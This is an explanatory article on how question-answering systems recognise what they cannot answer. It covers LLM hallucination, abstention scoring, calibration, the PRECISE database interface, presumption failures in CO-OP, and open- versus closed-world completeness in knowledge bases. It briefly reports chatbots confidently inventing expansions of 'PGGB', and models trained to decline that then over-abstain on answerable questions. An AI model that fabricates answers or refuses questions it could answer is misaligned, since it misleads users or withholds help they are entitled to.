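# Knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, from database question answering to language models

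## What does it mean for a question-answering system to know the limits of its knowledge?

A question-answering system is a computer program that answers questions asked in ordinary language. The two main kinds differ in where they store facts.

One kind of question-answering system gets its answers from a database, a collection of records organized so that a program can search it. Most databases consist of tables, and every database has a schema, which lists the tables, columns, entity types and relations it can record. The system translates the question into a logical form, a formal query in a language such as SQL, then runs the query and returns the result. A knowledge base serves the same purpose but stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Paris, capital of, France". Wikidata is a large public knowledge base.

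The other kind is a language model, a program that gives a probability to every possible next word in a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers, until those probabilities fit a very large body of writing. The model answers a question by producing one likely word after another. Without outside help, it can supply only facts stored in its parameters during training, and nobody can print those facts out as a list.

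A source's coverage is what it contains, which determines the questions it can answer. In a practical sense, a system knows the limits of its knowledge if it answers the questions it would get right and declines the rest. Language models often fail at this. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer. Researchers call such plausible false statements hallucinations. A program looking up PGGB in a table of acronyms that lacked it would have found no row.

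### Four ways a question can fail

Suppose a small college keeps the following table, and that each course has at most one teacher.

| Course | Teacher | Room |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Okafor | 12 |
| Botany | Lindqvist | 7 |
| Chemistry | | 3 |
| Drama | Okafor | 9 |

The system cannot answer "How many students take Algebra?" because the database schema has no column for enrolment, and so the question has no correct logical form. A program can discover this from the column names alone.

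"Who teaches Chemistry?" fails for a different reason. The table has a place for the teacher's name, but it is empty, so a correct query returns a blank. Economics, which has no row at all, is a harder case. The college may not offer it, or a clerk may have forgotten to enter it. Under the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not recorded as false, the system would conclude that there is no such course.

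The question "In which room does Lindqvist teach Algebra?" falsely presumes that Lindqvist teaches Algebra, when Okafor does. A faithful query looks for a row containing both "Lindqvist" and "Algebra" and returns nothing. This empty result looks the same as one caused by a missing entry, although the table contains the information needed to correct the asker. A looser query that omitted the teacher's name would return room 12, where Algebra meets, but would not correct the asker's mistake.

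The table contains the answer to "Who gives Botany?", but a system can miss it by misreading the question. If its dictionary doesn't list "teaches" as a meaning of "gives", it may search the Teacher column for somebody called Botany, find nobody, and report that it has no information. The asker can't tell this from a real gap in the records. A misreading can also produce a confident wrong answer, such as "7".

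Each question needs a different remedy: a new column, a phone call to the clerk, a correction to the asker, or a better dictionary. A database system can detect a problem at separate steps, because it must first build a query and then inspect what the query returned. A language model has no schema or blank cell to check, so it can answer any of the four questions with a fluent name or number.

This does not make the database the better system overall, because the college's table can only answer questions about three columns. Kalai and colleagues do accept that, for the titles of books and articles, a neural network such as a language model is less reliable than a database filled from the same training data.

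### What "I don't know" can report

The blank beside Chemistry could mean that the college has not yet chosen a teacher, in which case nobody knows who will teach the course and searching will not help. It could also mean that the college has appointed somebody but the table does not record it, so the asker should try another source. For "Who gives Botany?", the table contains the answer but the system cannot find it, and rewording the question may be enough. A system could answer "I don't know" in all three cases, and the asker could not tell from that answer alone whether to give up, look elsewhere or ask again.

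OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* argues that models will never be perfectly accurate, whatever their size or the quality of their search, because some real questions have no available answer. Better accuracy alone therefore cannot eliminate hallucination, but the article argues that hallucination is still avoidable because a model can decline to answer.

The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) gives definitions for language models that fit these states fairly well. It treats a piece of knowledge as a set of differently worded questions with their answers, and looks at the probability that a model gives to the right answer under each wording. The model has the fact securely if that probability exceeds a fixed threshold under every wording tested. If it exceeds the threshold under only some wordings, the fact is in the parameters, but some prompts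 will not bring it out. If it does so under none, the fact is absent from this model, though people know it. The last category is knowledge that no human has.

This distinction is hard to apply to language models. Anyone can open the college's table and see whether a fact is there. But a tester can try only some of the possible wordings of a question on a model, so repeated failures never quite prove that the fact is absent. The tester can only estimate whether it is "not held" or "not found".

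### When declining pays

Abstention here means declining to answer because the system doesn't know the answer or because the question has none. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly, for any refusal to answer, and groups the reasons by whether they concern the question, the model's knowledge or human values. Refusing a harmful request falls under human values and is a separate subject, because a model may refuse to explain how to make a poison even when it could answer correctly.

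Whether to abstain is a decision under uncertainty, and a little arithmetic shows where the line falls. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*c*, so that *c* is the cost of an error. If the system's best answer has probability *p* of being right, then answering earns on average

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *c* = *p*(1 + *c*) − *c*.

Abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore better when *p*(1 + *c*) is greater than *c*, which is to say when

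*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

With *c* = 0 the threshold is 0. A wrong answer scores the same as no answer, so the system should guess whenever it has some chance of being right. Ordinary right-or-wrong marking works this way. With *c* = 1 the threshold is 1/2, and the system should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With *c* = 3 the threshold is 3/4.

An examiner may instead choose a threshold *t* first and then calculate the penalty *c* that produces it. Solving *t* = *c*/(1 + *c*) for *c* gives *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes printing this penalty in a test's instructions and suggests 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 as natural thresholds, which give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The preprint misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects it.

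Other scoring scales lead to the same rule. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues leave errors at 0 and give *t* points for abstaining because, they argue, people can more easily see that they should guess only when their chance of being right exceeds a guaranteed 0.75. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering scores *p* − *t* on average. Shifting or stretching a scale in this way changes the scores but not the best decision.

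C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, derived the rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters on cheques and other business documents (the paper is reprinted in Agrawala's 1977 collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns*). Chow assigned a loss of *w*<sub>c</sub> to a correct reading, *w*<sub>r</sub> to a rejection and *w*<sub>m</sub> to a misreading. The machine should accept the most probable character only if its probability reaches (*w*<sub>m</sub> − *w*<sub>r</sub>)/(*w*<sub>m</sub> − *w*<sub>c</sub>). With losses of −1, 0 and *c*, this threshold is *c*/(1 + *c*). Chow also proved that no other rule with the same share of rejections makes fewer errors. Later writers often credit the rule to Chow's 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which works out how errors and rejections vary together.

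None of this determines *c*, which depends on what happens after a wrong answer. As Kalai and colleagues observe, an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. A system given no value for *c* still behaves as if it had one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's open model Gemma 27B could abstain but was given no threshold, and it answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. If that confidence were accurate, the formula would put the implied *c* at roughly 0.63, less than the value of a right answer.

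### Calibration

The rule needs the true chance of being right, but a system has only its own estimate. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Kalai and colleagues borrow the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. If the forecasts are calibrated, it rained on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage.

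Poor calibration can make a correct rule lose points. A system might attach 80% confidence to answers that are right only 60% of the time. With *c* = 3 the threshold is 75%, so the system answers, and each answer scores on average 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6. It would have scored higher by abstaining. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classifiers, concludes more generally that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* warns that announcing the penalty does not correct the estimates. Kalai and colleagues found this problem in four leading models of late 2025. They stated the scoring rule alongside each factual question, and every model scored below zero at stakes equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9.

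A system can be calibrated and still be of little use. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. For abstention to work, a system must assign higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

### Trading answers for accuracy

The answer rate of a system that sometimes declines to answer is the share of questions it answers. Its error rate among answered questions is the share of those answers that are wrong. Papers on selective prediction, the study of classifiers that may decline, usually call the answer rate "coverage", but here that word refers only to what a source contains. A third measure is over-abstention, which means declining a question the system could have answered correctly.

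In a hypothetical example, a system's best answers to ten questions have confidences of 98, 95, 88, 85, 80, 70, 60, 45, 35 and 20%. The answers at 70, 45 and 20% are wrong and the other seven are right. The average confidence is about 68% and the accuracy is 70%, which is good agreement for such a small sample. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold, including the total score under three different penalties for a wrong answer.

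| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Error rate among answered | Over-abstentions | Score, *c* = 0 | Score, *c* = 1 | Score, *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 0 | 7 | 4 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 1 | 14% | 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 removes two wrong answers and one right one. Raising it to 0.75 removes the last wrong answer and another right one. Any further increase can only remove right answers, and the system loses three more of them. Answering everything is the best policy when errors carry no penalty, but it scores below zero when each error carries a penalty of 3.

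Published error rates are not all comparable, because authors divide by different totals. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, count errors as a share of all inputs, including rejected ones. By their measure, the system in the second row has an error rate of 10%, because it made one mistake in ten questions.

People who cannot say how bad an error is compared with not answering can set a target instead. They might limit the error rate among answered questions and maximize the number of answers, or set a minimum answer rate and minimize errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, prove that both targets lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. The system answers when the expected loss is below a cut-off and chooses at random whether to answer when the loss equals the cut-off. The confidence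 scores then only need to rank the questions correctly from safest to riskiest, because a developer can find the cut-off by testing the system on questions with known answers.

Either target also prevents a system from looking reliable by declining every question, which would avoid all mistakes. Some training methods push models in that direction. Wen and colleagues report that models trained on examples of declining learn to abstain, but often also decline questions they could have answered.

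## How did database interfaces recognise questions they could not interpret?

A natural language interface to a database can decline a question before searching any records if it detects that it has failed to turn the question into a query. Early interfaces often missed such failures. Some only looked for patterns, such as the word "capital" followed by the name of a country, and ignored the rest of the sentence. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) describes one such system that was asked for the titles of employees in Los Angeles. The system read "in" as the postal abbreviation for Indiana and listed the state where each employee worked.

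To avoid mistakes, PRECISE, a University of Washington program, declines to answer a question unless it can account for every word. Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz (2003), in *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, call a question "semantically tractable" if it passes the program's checks. The checks use no confidence score or threshold.

### How PRECISE matches words to a database

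PRECISE starts by building a lexicon that links words to parts of the database. It collects table names, column names and stored values, splits them into words and reduces each word to its stem. It then adds synonyms from WordNet, a general-purpose electronic dictionary. A token is a set of stems that matches some part of the database. "Require experience" and "need experience", for instance, are both tokens for a column called Required Experience. One token can match several things, so "HP" in a database of job advertisements may be an employer or a make of computer.

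The program tries to divide each question into tokens so that every word belongs to exactly one, except for a fixed list of words such as "the" and "a" that make no difference to the query. If any other word is missing from the lexicon, it rejects the question. The rule is strict because skipping a single word can reverse a question's meaning. For example, a program that ignored "outside" in "Which jobs are outside Austin?" would list the jobs in Austin.

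The tokens must also fit together as a query:

- Each token matches a different part of the database, and at least one is a question word such as "what".
- Every value has a column that can hold it, and no column serves two values. The question may leave the column unnamed, as "French restaurants" does with the Cuisine column.
- If the question does name a column, it also supplies a value for that column.
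- If the question names a table, that table contains one of the matched columns or values.

These pairings must agree with the sentence's grammar, which a separate program called a parser works out. Popescu and colleagues use the term "valid mapping" for an assignment that meets all the conditions.

### "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?"

Suppose the database has one table, Job, with columns for Description, Platform and Company. In the question above, "jobs" matches the table and "system" is a synonym for the Platform column. The other three tokens stand for values, and PRECISE treats "what" as a value still to be found.

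| Token | Possible match | Column it would use |
|---|---|---|
| what | the value asked for | Description |
| HP | a company or a platform | Company or Platform |
| Unix | a platform | Platform |

The program chooses between the two meanings of "HP" by representing the possibilities as a network of pipes and calculating the maximum flow through it. Each value token sends out one unit of flow, which passes through a matching value and then through that value's column. Each column lets only one unit through. The flow leaves the network by two final pipes, one for columns the question names and one for columns it leaves implicit. The first has a capacity of 1, because the question names one column. The second has a capacity of 2, the number of value tokens minus the number of named columns.

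If HP uses the Platform column, Unix has no route and the total flow is 2. If HP uses Company, then Unix can use Platform, "what" can use Description, and the flow is 3. Every value token now has a place. PRECISE next confirms that "jobs" names a table containing the matched columns, and that the grammar links "HP" to "jobs" and "Unix" to "system". It then writes the query:

`SELECT DISTINCT Description FROM Job WHERE Company = 'HP' AND Platform = 'Unix'`

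If "Windows" replaces "HP" in the question and the database lists Windows only as a platform, then "Windows" and "Unix" must both map to the Platform column, which can take only one of them. The maximum flow is 2, but the question has three value tokens, so no valid mapping exists. PRECISE rejects the question and asks the user for a paraphrase, even though its lexicon contains every word.

Replacing "jobs" with "salaries" makes the question fail earlier. The table has no salary column, and if nothing else in the database matches the word, no division into tokens covers the whole question. PRECISE again prompts the user for a paraphrase, but rephrasing can't help because the database holds no salaries. A paraphrase could succeed for "Who gives Botany?" in the college example.

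Some questions have more than one valid mapping. In "What are the systems analyst jobs in Austin?", "systems analyst" may be a job title, or "systems" may be a field of work and "analyst" the title. When the mappings lead to different queries, PRECISE prompts the user to choose between them.

### Tests of PRECISE

Popescu and colleagues tested PRECISE on three databases, using several hundred questions for each. Raymond Mooney's research group had collected the questions, and an expert had written the correct query for each. PRECISE answered 97% of the questions about restaurants, 88% of those about jobs and 77.5% of those about US geography. Every query it produced agreed with the expert's. Popescu and colleagues counted a question as tractable when PRECISE returned an answer, so the percentages measure only how often it answered.

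PRECISE rejected geography questions for various reasons. "What are some of the neighborhoods of Chicago?" contains a word missing from the lexicon. Another question asked for the population density of major cities, but the database gives densities only for states. Others needed database functions that PRECISE could not yet use, and rejecting those was over-abstention if the data held the answer.

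The same test also covered two other interfaces, Microsoft's English Query and a system from Mooney's group that learned from example questions paired with queries. Both also declined some questions, but they gave some wrong answers because they ignored parts of a sentence that they failed to analyse. English Query also mistook some county names for city names. The learning system answered slightly more questions than PRECISE, though the difference was statistically significant only for the jobs database.

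Popescu and colleagues then collected 70 new questions per database from graduate students at their own university. The learning system's precision, meaning the share of its answers that were right, fell by an average of 5.6%. PRECISE still made no mistakes. It had not been trained on example questions, so a change in phrasing could make it answer fewer questions without making its answers less reliable.

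### What the guarantee leaves out

Popescu and colleagues also prove that PRECISE returns all the valid mappings and no invalid ones for any semantically tractable question, and rejects every other question. A program that stopped at the first valid mapping would not detect that a question was ambiguous. But the theorem takes the lexicon and the parser's output as given, and a valid mapping can still differ from what the asker meant.

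PRECISE can misinterpret the HP question in this way. HP sold computers that ran Unix, and somebody looking for work on those machines, at any employer, might type the same words. PRECISE would list only jobs at HP. Every word matches and only one mapping is valid, so the program neither rejects the question nor asks which meaning the user intended. Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues accept in a follow-up paper, *Modern Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (2004), that PRECISE will misinterpret a term that a person uses differently from the lexicon.

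They also measured how much the parser matters, using 448 questions about air travel. With a parser trained on newspaper text, PRECISE found the right query for only 61.9%. In "List all flights", for example, the parser labelled the verb "list" as a noun. The team labelled the parts of speech in 150 questions, retrained part of the parser on them, and used the lexicon to override some of its grammatical analysis. Accuracy rose to 94.0%. These figures count a question as correct if the right query was among those returned, and PRECISE sometimes returned two. They do not separate rejected questions from misread ones, so it is unclear how often a bad parse led to a wrong answer instead of a request for a paraphrase.

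The theorem also says nothing about gaps in the records, such as the college's missing Chemistry teacher.

### Questions that do not fit the database's structure

Some questions fail because the user is wrong about what the database describes. In *Failures in Natural Language Systems* (1980), Mays calls these "user failures" and distinguishes them from "system failures", in which the program cannot interpret the question. The user's mistaken belief is a presumption, something the user must take to be true for the question to be worth asking. A user who asks "Which faculty members teach CSE110?" presumes that faculty members teach courses, that CSE110 is a course and that some faculty member teaches it.

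A presumption can fail because of the database's content or its structure. If the database can record who teaches what but lists no teacher for CSE110, the content is at fault, and adding a record would fix it. If the database has no way to connect faculty with teaching, the structure is at fault, and the presumption will fail every time somebody asks until a designer changes the schema. Mays observes that contents may change by the hour, while structures usually last for months or years. A program can also find structural failures without searching the records, whereas S. Jerrold Kaplan's CO-OP system had to search them to find failures of content.

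Mays's main example is the question "Which faculty take courses?", put to a university database. The program finds no "take" relation between faculty and courses, so the question fails structurally. It then looks for relations that do exist by keeping two parts of the failed one and varying the third, and finds that faculty teach courses and students take them. It replies that it does not believe faculty can take courses and lists the two relations it found, so the user learns why the question failed and what to ask instead.

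A subtler case is "Which teachers that advise students take courses?" Each part makes sense, because faculty advise students and students take courses. But faculty and students are mutually exclusive in the database model, so no teacher can satisfy both parts. Mays proposes replying with both of these facts about faculty and students and explaining that nobody can belong to both groups.

Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe a similar check for a company database that stores salaries only for employees. The question "What is the salary of each client?" can be translated into a well-formed query, but the query would return nothing. Before running it, the interface can check a hierarchy of classes in which "client" and "employee" are separate kinds of person. The salary relation requires an employee, so the interface can report the mismatch. It accepts "What is the salary of each technician?"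 because the hierarchy lists technicians as employees.

These checks depend on an accurate and complete model of the database's subject. If a professor may enrol in an evening class but the designer has not provided for it, the program will wrongly tell the user that faculty cannot take courses. Mays's program detected missing relations and columns. Mays also wanted it to flag meaningless calculations, such as an average social security number, but that required information about the purpose of each column, which the model did not yet contain.

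### Out-of-date records

A database can also return a wrong answer to a question it has interpreted correctly. Mays gives the example of asking a naval database for the position of the *Kitty Hawk*, an American aircraft carrier. The asker presumes that the recorded position is current. That may be true for friendly ships, but the recorded positions of enemy ships may be badly out of date.

Mays classes this as a failure of content, because the program must check when somebody last updated that ship's record. If reports always take too long to reach the database, the problem becomes structural, and the program could tell every user that it never has current positions. Mays had not yet built such a check. It would need a date for each entry and a rule for how quickly that kind of fact becomes outdated, neither of which the program could get by matching the words of the question. The rule would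 have to vary by kind of fact because a ship's position may be useless after a day, while its length stays the same for years.

### Was it the wording or the database?

Users often could not tell why an interface had rejected a question. Androutsopoulos and colleagues distinguish a system's linguistic coverage, the range of wordings it can process, from its conceptual coverage, the range of subjects it has information about. They report that some users kept rephrasing questions about salaries when the system held no salary data, while others gave up on questions that the system could have answered if they had been worded differently.

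The complaint goes back to Harry Tennant's tests of PLANES, an interface to records of aircraft flights and maintenance. In *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors* (1980), Tennant asks readers to guess which of twelve ordinary-looking questions PLANES understood. It understood five. It could interpret "What types of aircraft are there" but not "What planes do you know about". Users who met several failures concluded that PLANES could understand very little, and many then failed to solve problems that Tennant had designed to be within its abilities (Tennant, Ross and colleagues, *Menu-Based Natural Language Understanding*, 1983).

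Much of the trouble came from questions about subjects the interfaces did not cover. Tennant asked people who knew about aircraft, but had never used PLANES, to write problems for other users. The problems were reasonable, but most lay outside the system's conceptual coverage, and users rarely solved them. Tennant concludes in *What Makes Evaluation Hard?* (1981) that a success rate means little unless the evaluator can describe how well the problems match what the system covers. For the same reason, PRECISE's answer rates could be much lower on questions from people who had never seen a description of the database.

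In 1978 the planning department of White Plains, New York, used an IBM interface called TQA to query its land records. Damerau's *Operating Statistics for The Transformational Question Answering System* (1981) reports that TQA processed 513 of 788 questions to completion. TQA failed to find a word in its dictionary 119 times, even though the planners knew the files so well that they could often recite the codes used in them.

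### What designers did about it

One remedy was a more specific error message, which some interfaces used to report an unknown word, a sentence that was too complex or a concept missing from the database. Sparck Jones (1988) argues in *Robust, cooperative and transportable natural language front ends to databases* that such messages are often less helpful than they look. Suppose that a database records who supplies parts but not who makes them, and a user asks, "Does Jones manufacture green parts?" The program may reply that "manufacture" is not in its lexicon. The user might then try "make" or "produce", which will not help either.

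Different mistakes can cause the same breakdown. "Jons" may be a misspelling of "Jones" or the name of a supplier that the user wrongly believes is in the records. A parser may stop at one word because of a problem with an earlier one. Correcting the apparent mistake automatically is therefore risky, and Sparck Jones advises showing the user any correction.

Some interfaces, including TQA, translated their queries back into English before giving the answer. A paraphrase such as "jobs at the company HP that use the Unix platform" would let a careful user notice the misreading that PRECISE's guarantee does not rule out. Paraphrasing cannot help when the interface fails to turn a question into a query.

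Other interfaces let users find out what the database contained. ASK could answer "What is known about ships?" by listing the kinds of ship in its records and the attributes it stored for them. In NLMenu, from Texas Instruments, users built a question by choosing words from menus instead of typing. After each choice, the menus showed only the words that could come next. If the database had no salaries, users could see that no menu offered them.

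Tennant and colleagues claim a "0% failure rate" for NLMenu because its menus let users enter only questions the system can interpret. That figure doesn't count questions users wanted to ask but could not build from the menus. In the pilot studies, however, both experienced and inexperienced computer users solved all the problems they were given. Androutsopoulos and colleagues note that searching through menus becomes tedious when questions are long.

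For interfaces that still accepted free typing, a really useful refusal required knowledge beyond the database. Sparck Jones considers the question "Does Jones supply bronze screws?", asked of a database that records the colours and weights of parts but not their materials. To explain that materials are missing, the program needs the information that bronze is a material and that material, like colour and weight, is a physical property. The records don't contain this information, so somebody has to supply it for each new subject. PRECISE did not have such knowledge either. Popescu and colleagues left better explanations for future work, and suggested that the program might one day tell a user that it had no geographical information outside the United States.

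## When a database finds nothing, is the answer "no" or "unknown"?

An empty result looks the same whether a fact is false or missing from the database, so a system has to assume something about how complete the records are before it can choose between "no" and "unknown".

### Open and closed worlds

In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) illustrates the choice with four teachers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and three students, A, B and C. In the records, *a* teaches A and B, *b* teaches B, and *c* teaches C. If asked who does not teach B, most people would answer *c* and *d*.

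Under the open-world assumption, which treats whatever the records lack as unknown, the question has no answers. The records don't show that *c* teaches B, but they don't rule it out either. To get the expected answer, somebody would have to enter the negative facts too. Four teachers and three students make twelve pairs, and the database holds four of them, so this example needs eight negative facts. A college with 200 teachers and 5,000 students would need a positive or negative fact for each of a million pairs.

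The closed-world assumption makes those entries unnecessary by treating anything missing from the records as false. The system finds the teachers of B, removes them from the list of all teachers, and returns *c* and *d*. This works only if the records have no gaps. If the record keeper did not know whether *a* teaches C and left out the row, the system would answer "no".

Reiter thought most applications met this condition and gave an airline's database as an example. If the database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a traveller can conclude that the flight does not go there. An airline decides which flights exist and has to list them to sell seats. A student register is similar, because nobody becomes a student without signing up.

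The closed-world assumption can also contradict the records. Suppose the college's database contains the statement that either Okafor or Lindqvist will teach Chemistry. The system cannot prove that Okafor will, so it concludes that Okafor won't. It concludes the same about Lindqvist, and together the two conclusions contradict the statement. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent database made up only of plain facts and if-then rules with a single conclusion.

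Volunteers write Wikidata, and it is much less complete than an airline timetable. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) reports that few of these volunteers edit outside a limited range of interests and that many entries have little data. According to *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues, 2016), Wikidata named the father of only 2% of the people in it, so the closed-world assumption would falsely imply that the other 98% had no father.

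The open-world assumption has the opposite fault, because it rules out "no" as an answer when a knowledge base stores only positive facts (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023, *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*). Asked whether Marie Curie was an Australian citizen, the system would have to answer "unknown". Most large knowledge bases use this assumption anyway.

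### CO-OP and the presumption that failed

Sometimes a query returns nothing because the asker is wrong about something more basic. Kaplan designed the CO-OP interface at the University of Pennsylvania to detect such mistakes. In *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, Kaplan imagines a user asking an ordinary interface which students got an F in the course CIS500 in spring 1977. The interface returns an empty list. The user asks whether anyone failed the course, and the answer is no. The user then asks how many people passed, and the answer is zero. Finally, the user asks whether the college gave CIS500 that spring and learns that it did not. Each answer is correct, but the first three leave the user believing that the course took place.

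Kaplan defines a presumption more precisely, as a statement that follows from every direct answer to a question, or from all but one. For example, "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" presumes that Sandy took them, although only "yes" implies this. Anyone who believed that Sandy had not taken them would already know the answer was "no" and would have no reason to ask.

CO-OP derives presumptions from the wording of the question. It represents "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" as a graph of four sets joined in a chain:

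students — Fs — courses — Linguistics

Any connected part of the chain is also a query, and the user presumes that it would find something. There are nine such parts, not counting the whole question.

| Sets in the part | What the user presumes to exist |
|---|---|
| One | students; Fs; courses; Linguistics |
| Two | students who got Fs; Fs in courses; Linguistics courses |
| Three | students who got Fs in courses; Fs in Linguistics courses |

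CO-OP first runs the whole query. If that returns nothing, it runs the query's parts and looks for the smallest one that also returns nothing. Suppose the database contains students, Fs and a Linguistics department, but no Linguistics courses. The query for Fs in Linguistics courses returns nothing, and so does the smaller query for Linguistics courses. CO-OP reports the smaller failure: "I don't know of any linguistics courses." This answers the original question, because nobody can have failed a course that does not exist. If every part finds something, the presumptions hold and a plain "none" is not misleading. In the CIS500 case, the user would learn from the first reply that the system had no record of the course that spring.

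The extra queries run only when the first one fails. They require no special knowledge of the subject, unlike Mays's structural checks, which depend on a model of who can do what. Kaplan tried CO-OP on a working database at the National Center for Atmospheric Research. When asked who sponsored active projects in mass storage, CO-OP replied that it knew of no projects in mass storage.

CO-OP could check only presumptions that corresponded to words in the question. Kaplan's example, "How many Bloody Marys did Bill down at the banquet?", presumes that the banquet served hard liquor, but no part of the graph would represent liquor. CO-OP also ignored presumptions about number. "Who is the contact at Nasa Headquarters?" presumes that there is only one contact, but the system listed several without comment.

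Finding the empty part of a question also doesn't settle whether the user or the database is wrong. If someone asks "In which room does Lindqvist teach Algebra?", the system can safely correct them, because the college's table lists Okafor as the teacher. "In which room does Lindqvist teach Chemistry?" also finds no match, but the table leaves the Chemistry teacher's name blank, so the asker may be right. CO-OP's wording, "I don't know of any", suits both cases. Changing it to "there are no" would require the closed-world assumption.

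Some empty results justify a firm "no" even when records are missing. Gaasterland, Godfrey and colleagues use integrity constraints, rules that a database's contents must always obey, in *Cooperative Answers in Database Systems*. If a rule says that nobody can be both male and female, a search for somebody who is both a mother and a father must fail, whatever records are added later. The system can explain the failure by citing the rule, though, as with Mays's checks, the answer is only as reliable as the rule.

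### Stating which parts are complete

Under a partial closed-world assumption, some parts of a knowledge base are closed and the rest are open. A person or program has to decide which parts are complete.

People can add a completeness assertion, a statement that a named part of the knowledge base contains every true fact of its kind. Razniewski and colleagues compare the actual knowledge base with an imagined ideal one that contains every true fact. The assertion is correct if a query for the named part gives the same result in both. Their example knowledge base lists eight people whom Marie Curie advised. If someone has asserted that this list is complete, the system can answer "no" when asked whether Curie advised Louis de Broglie, who is not on it. Without that assertion, it must answer "unknown".

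Completeness makes sense only for relations where it is clear what counts. Playing the violin was one of Albert Einstein's hobbies, but it is hard to say whether going for walks was another, so nobody could certify a list of his hobbies as complete.

Showing that the answer to a single question is complete may take several assertions. Darari, Razniewski and colleagues give the example of a query about the crew of A99 and their children. The data lists two crew members, Tony and Ted, and no children for Ted. The answer might be missing another crew member with a child, another child of Tony's, or a child of Ted's. Three assertions rule these out: the data contains all the crew, all of Tony's children, and all of Ted's children. The last assertion means that Ted has no children, since the data lists none. A program can then prove that the answer is complete.

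If one assertion is missing, the program may still be able to guarantee the answer to a related question. *Complete Approximations of Incomplete Queries* (2024) gives methods for narrowing or widening a query until the assertions cover it. Without the assertion about Ted's children, for instance, the program could still give a complete list of Tony's children or of the crew.

A count can also show how complete a list is. If a reliable source puts Curie's awards at 37 and the knowledge base lists two, its recall for her awards (the share of the true facts it contains) is 2/37, or about 5%. If the list and the count agree, and every entry is correct, the list is complete. Razniewski and colleagues describe a program that used 30 hand-written patterns to find statements in text about how many children people had. It obtained counts for about 86,200 people in Wikidata, and only 2.65% of them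 had a complete list of children there. The method works only if the count and the list cover the same things, which is not always clear. For example, a count of a university's staff may or may not include its cleaners.

Wikidata also lets editors record why a value is missing. Its glossary lists two special entries, "no value" and "unknown value", that can replace an ordinary value. In the college's table, these would show whether Chemistry had no teacher or had one whose name was unknown.

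Recording where a database is complete takes a lot of work. In *COOL-WD*, Darari, Prasojo and colleagues present a tool for adding completeness assertions to Wikidata, which then held over 150 million facts about more than 26 million entities. The tool had collected a little over 10,000 assertions. Razniewski and colleagues later counted about 20,600 uses of "no value". Assertions can also become outdated. For example, a complete list of a living author's books becomes incomplete when the author publishes another.

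### Guessing which parts are complete

The partial completeness assumption is a rule of thumb that requires no such work. If a knowledge base has at least one object for a subject and relation, the system assumes that it has them all. This is always right for a correctly recorded birthplace, because people are born in only one place. It is much less reliable for children. If a knowledge base listed only one of Barack Obama's two daughters, the system would wrongly treat the list as complete. When nothing is listed, the rule gives no grounds for answering "no".

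Galárraga and colleagues tried to do better by combining this rule with several other weak signals:

- The knowledge base has a certain number of objects, such as two parents.
- The subject is among the 5% with the most recorded facts.
- The list has not changed since an older version of the knowledge base.
- The subject belongs to a telling class. Somebody in the class of living people, for example, cannot have a missing place of death.
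- Other facts about the subject are present. A film entry that names a producer, for example, probably names the director too.

A program called AMIE learned which combinations of signals predicted completeness for each relation. It needed examples with known answers, and for some relations these followed from logic. For others, the team paid people to search the web for objects that the knowledge base lacked. Three people checked each case, looking only at the first four search results. The team kept the 55% of cases on which all three agreed, which made the labels more reliable but probably removed many of the hardest cases.

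AMIE learned from 80% of the examples and was tested on the rest. The table gives F1 scores for ten relations in YAGO, a knowledge base drawn largely from Wikipedia. A method gets a high F1 score only if most of the lists it declares complete are complete and it finds most of the complete lists. The first column of scores is for the closed-world assumption, which treats every list as complete.

| Relation | Closed-world assumption | Partial completeness assumption | Learned rules |
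|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Place of birth | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Parents | 1% | 54% | 100% |
| Citizenship | 4% | 98% | 100% |
| Director of a film | 40% | 96% | 100% |
| Place of death | 60% | 22% | 96% |
| Airport connections | 87% | 34% | 89% |
| Place of graduation | 89% | 4% | 87% |
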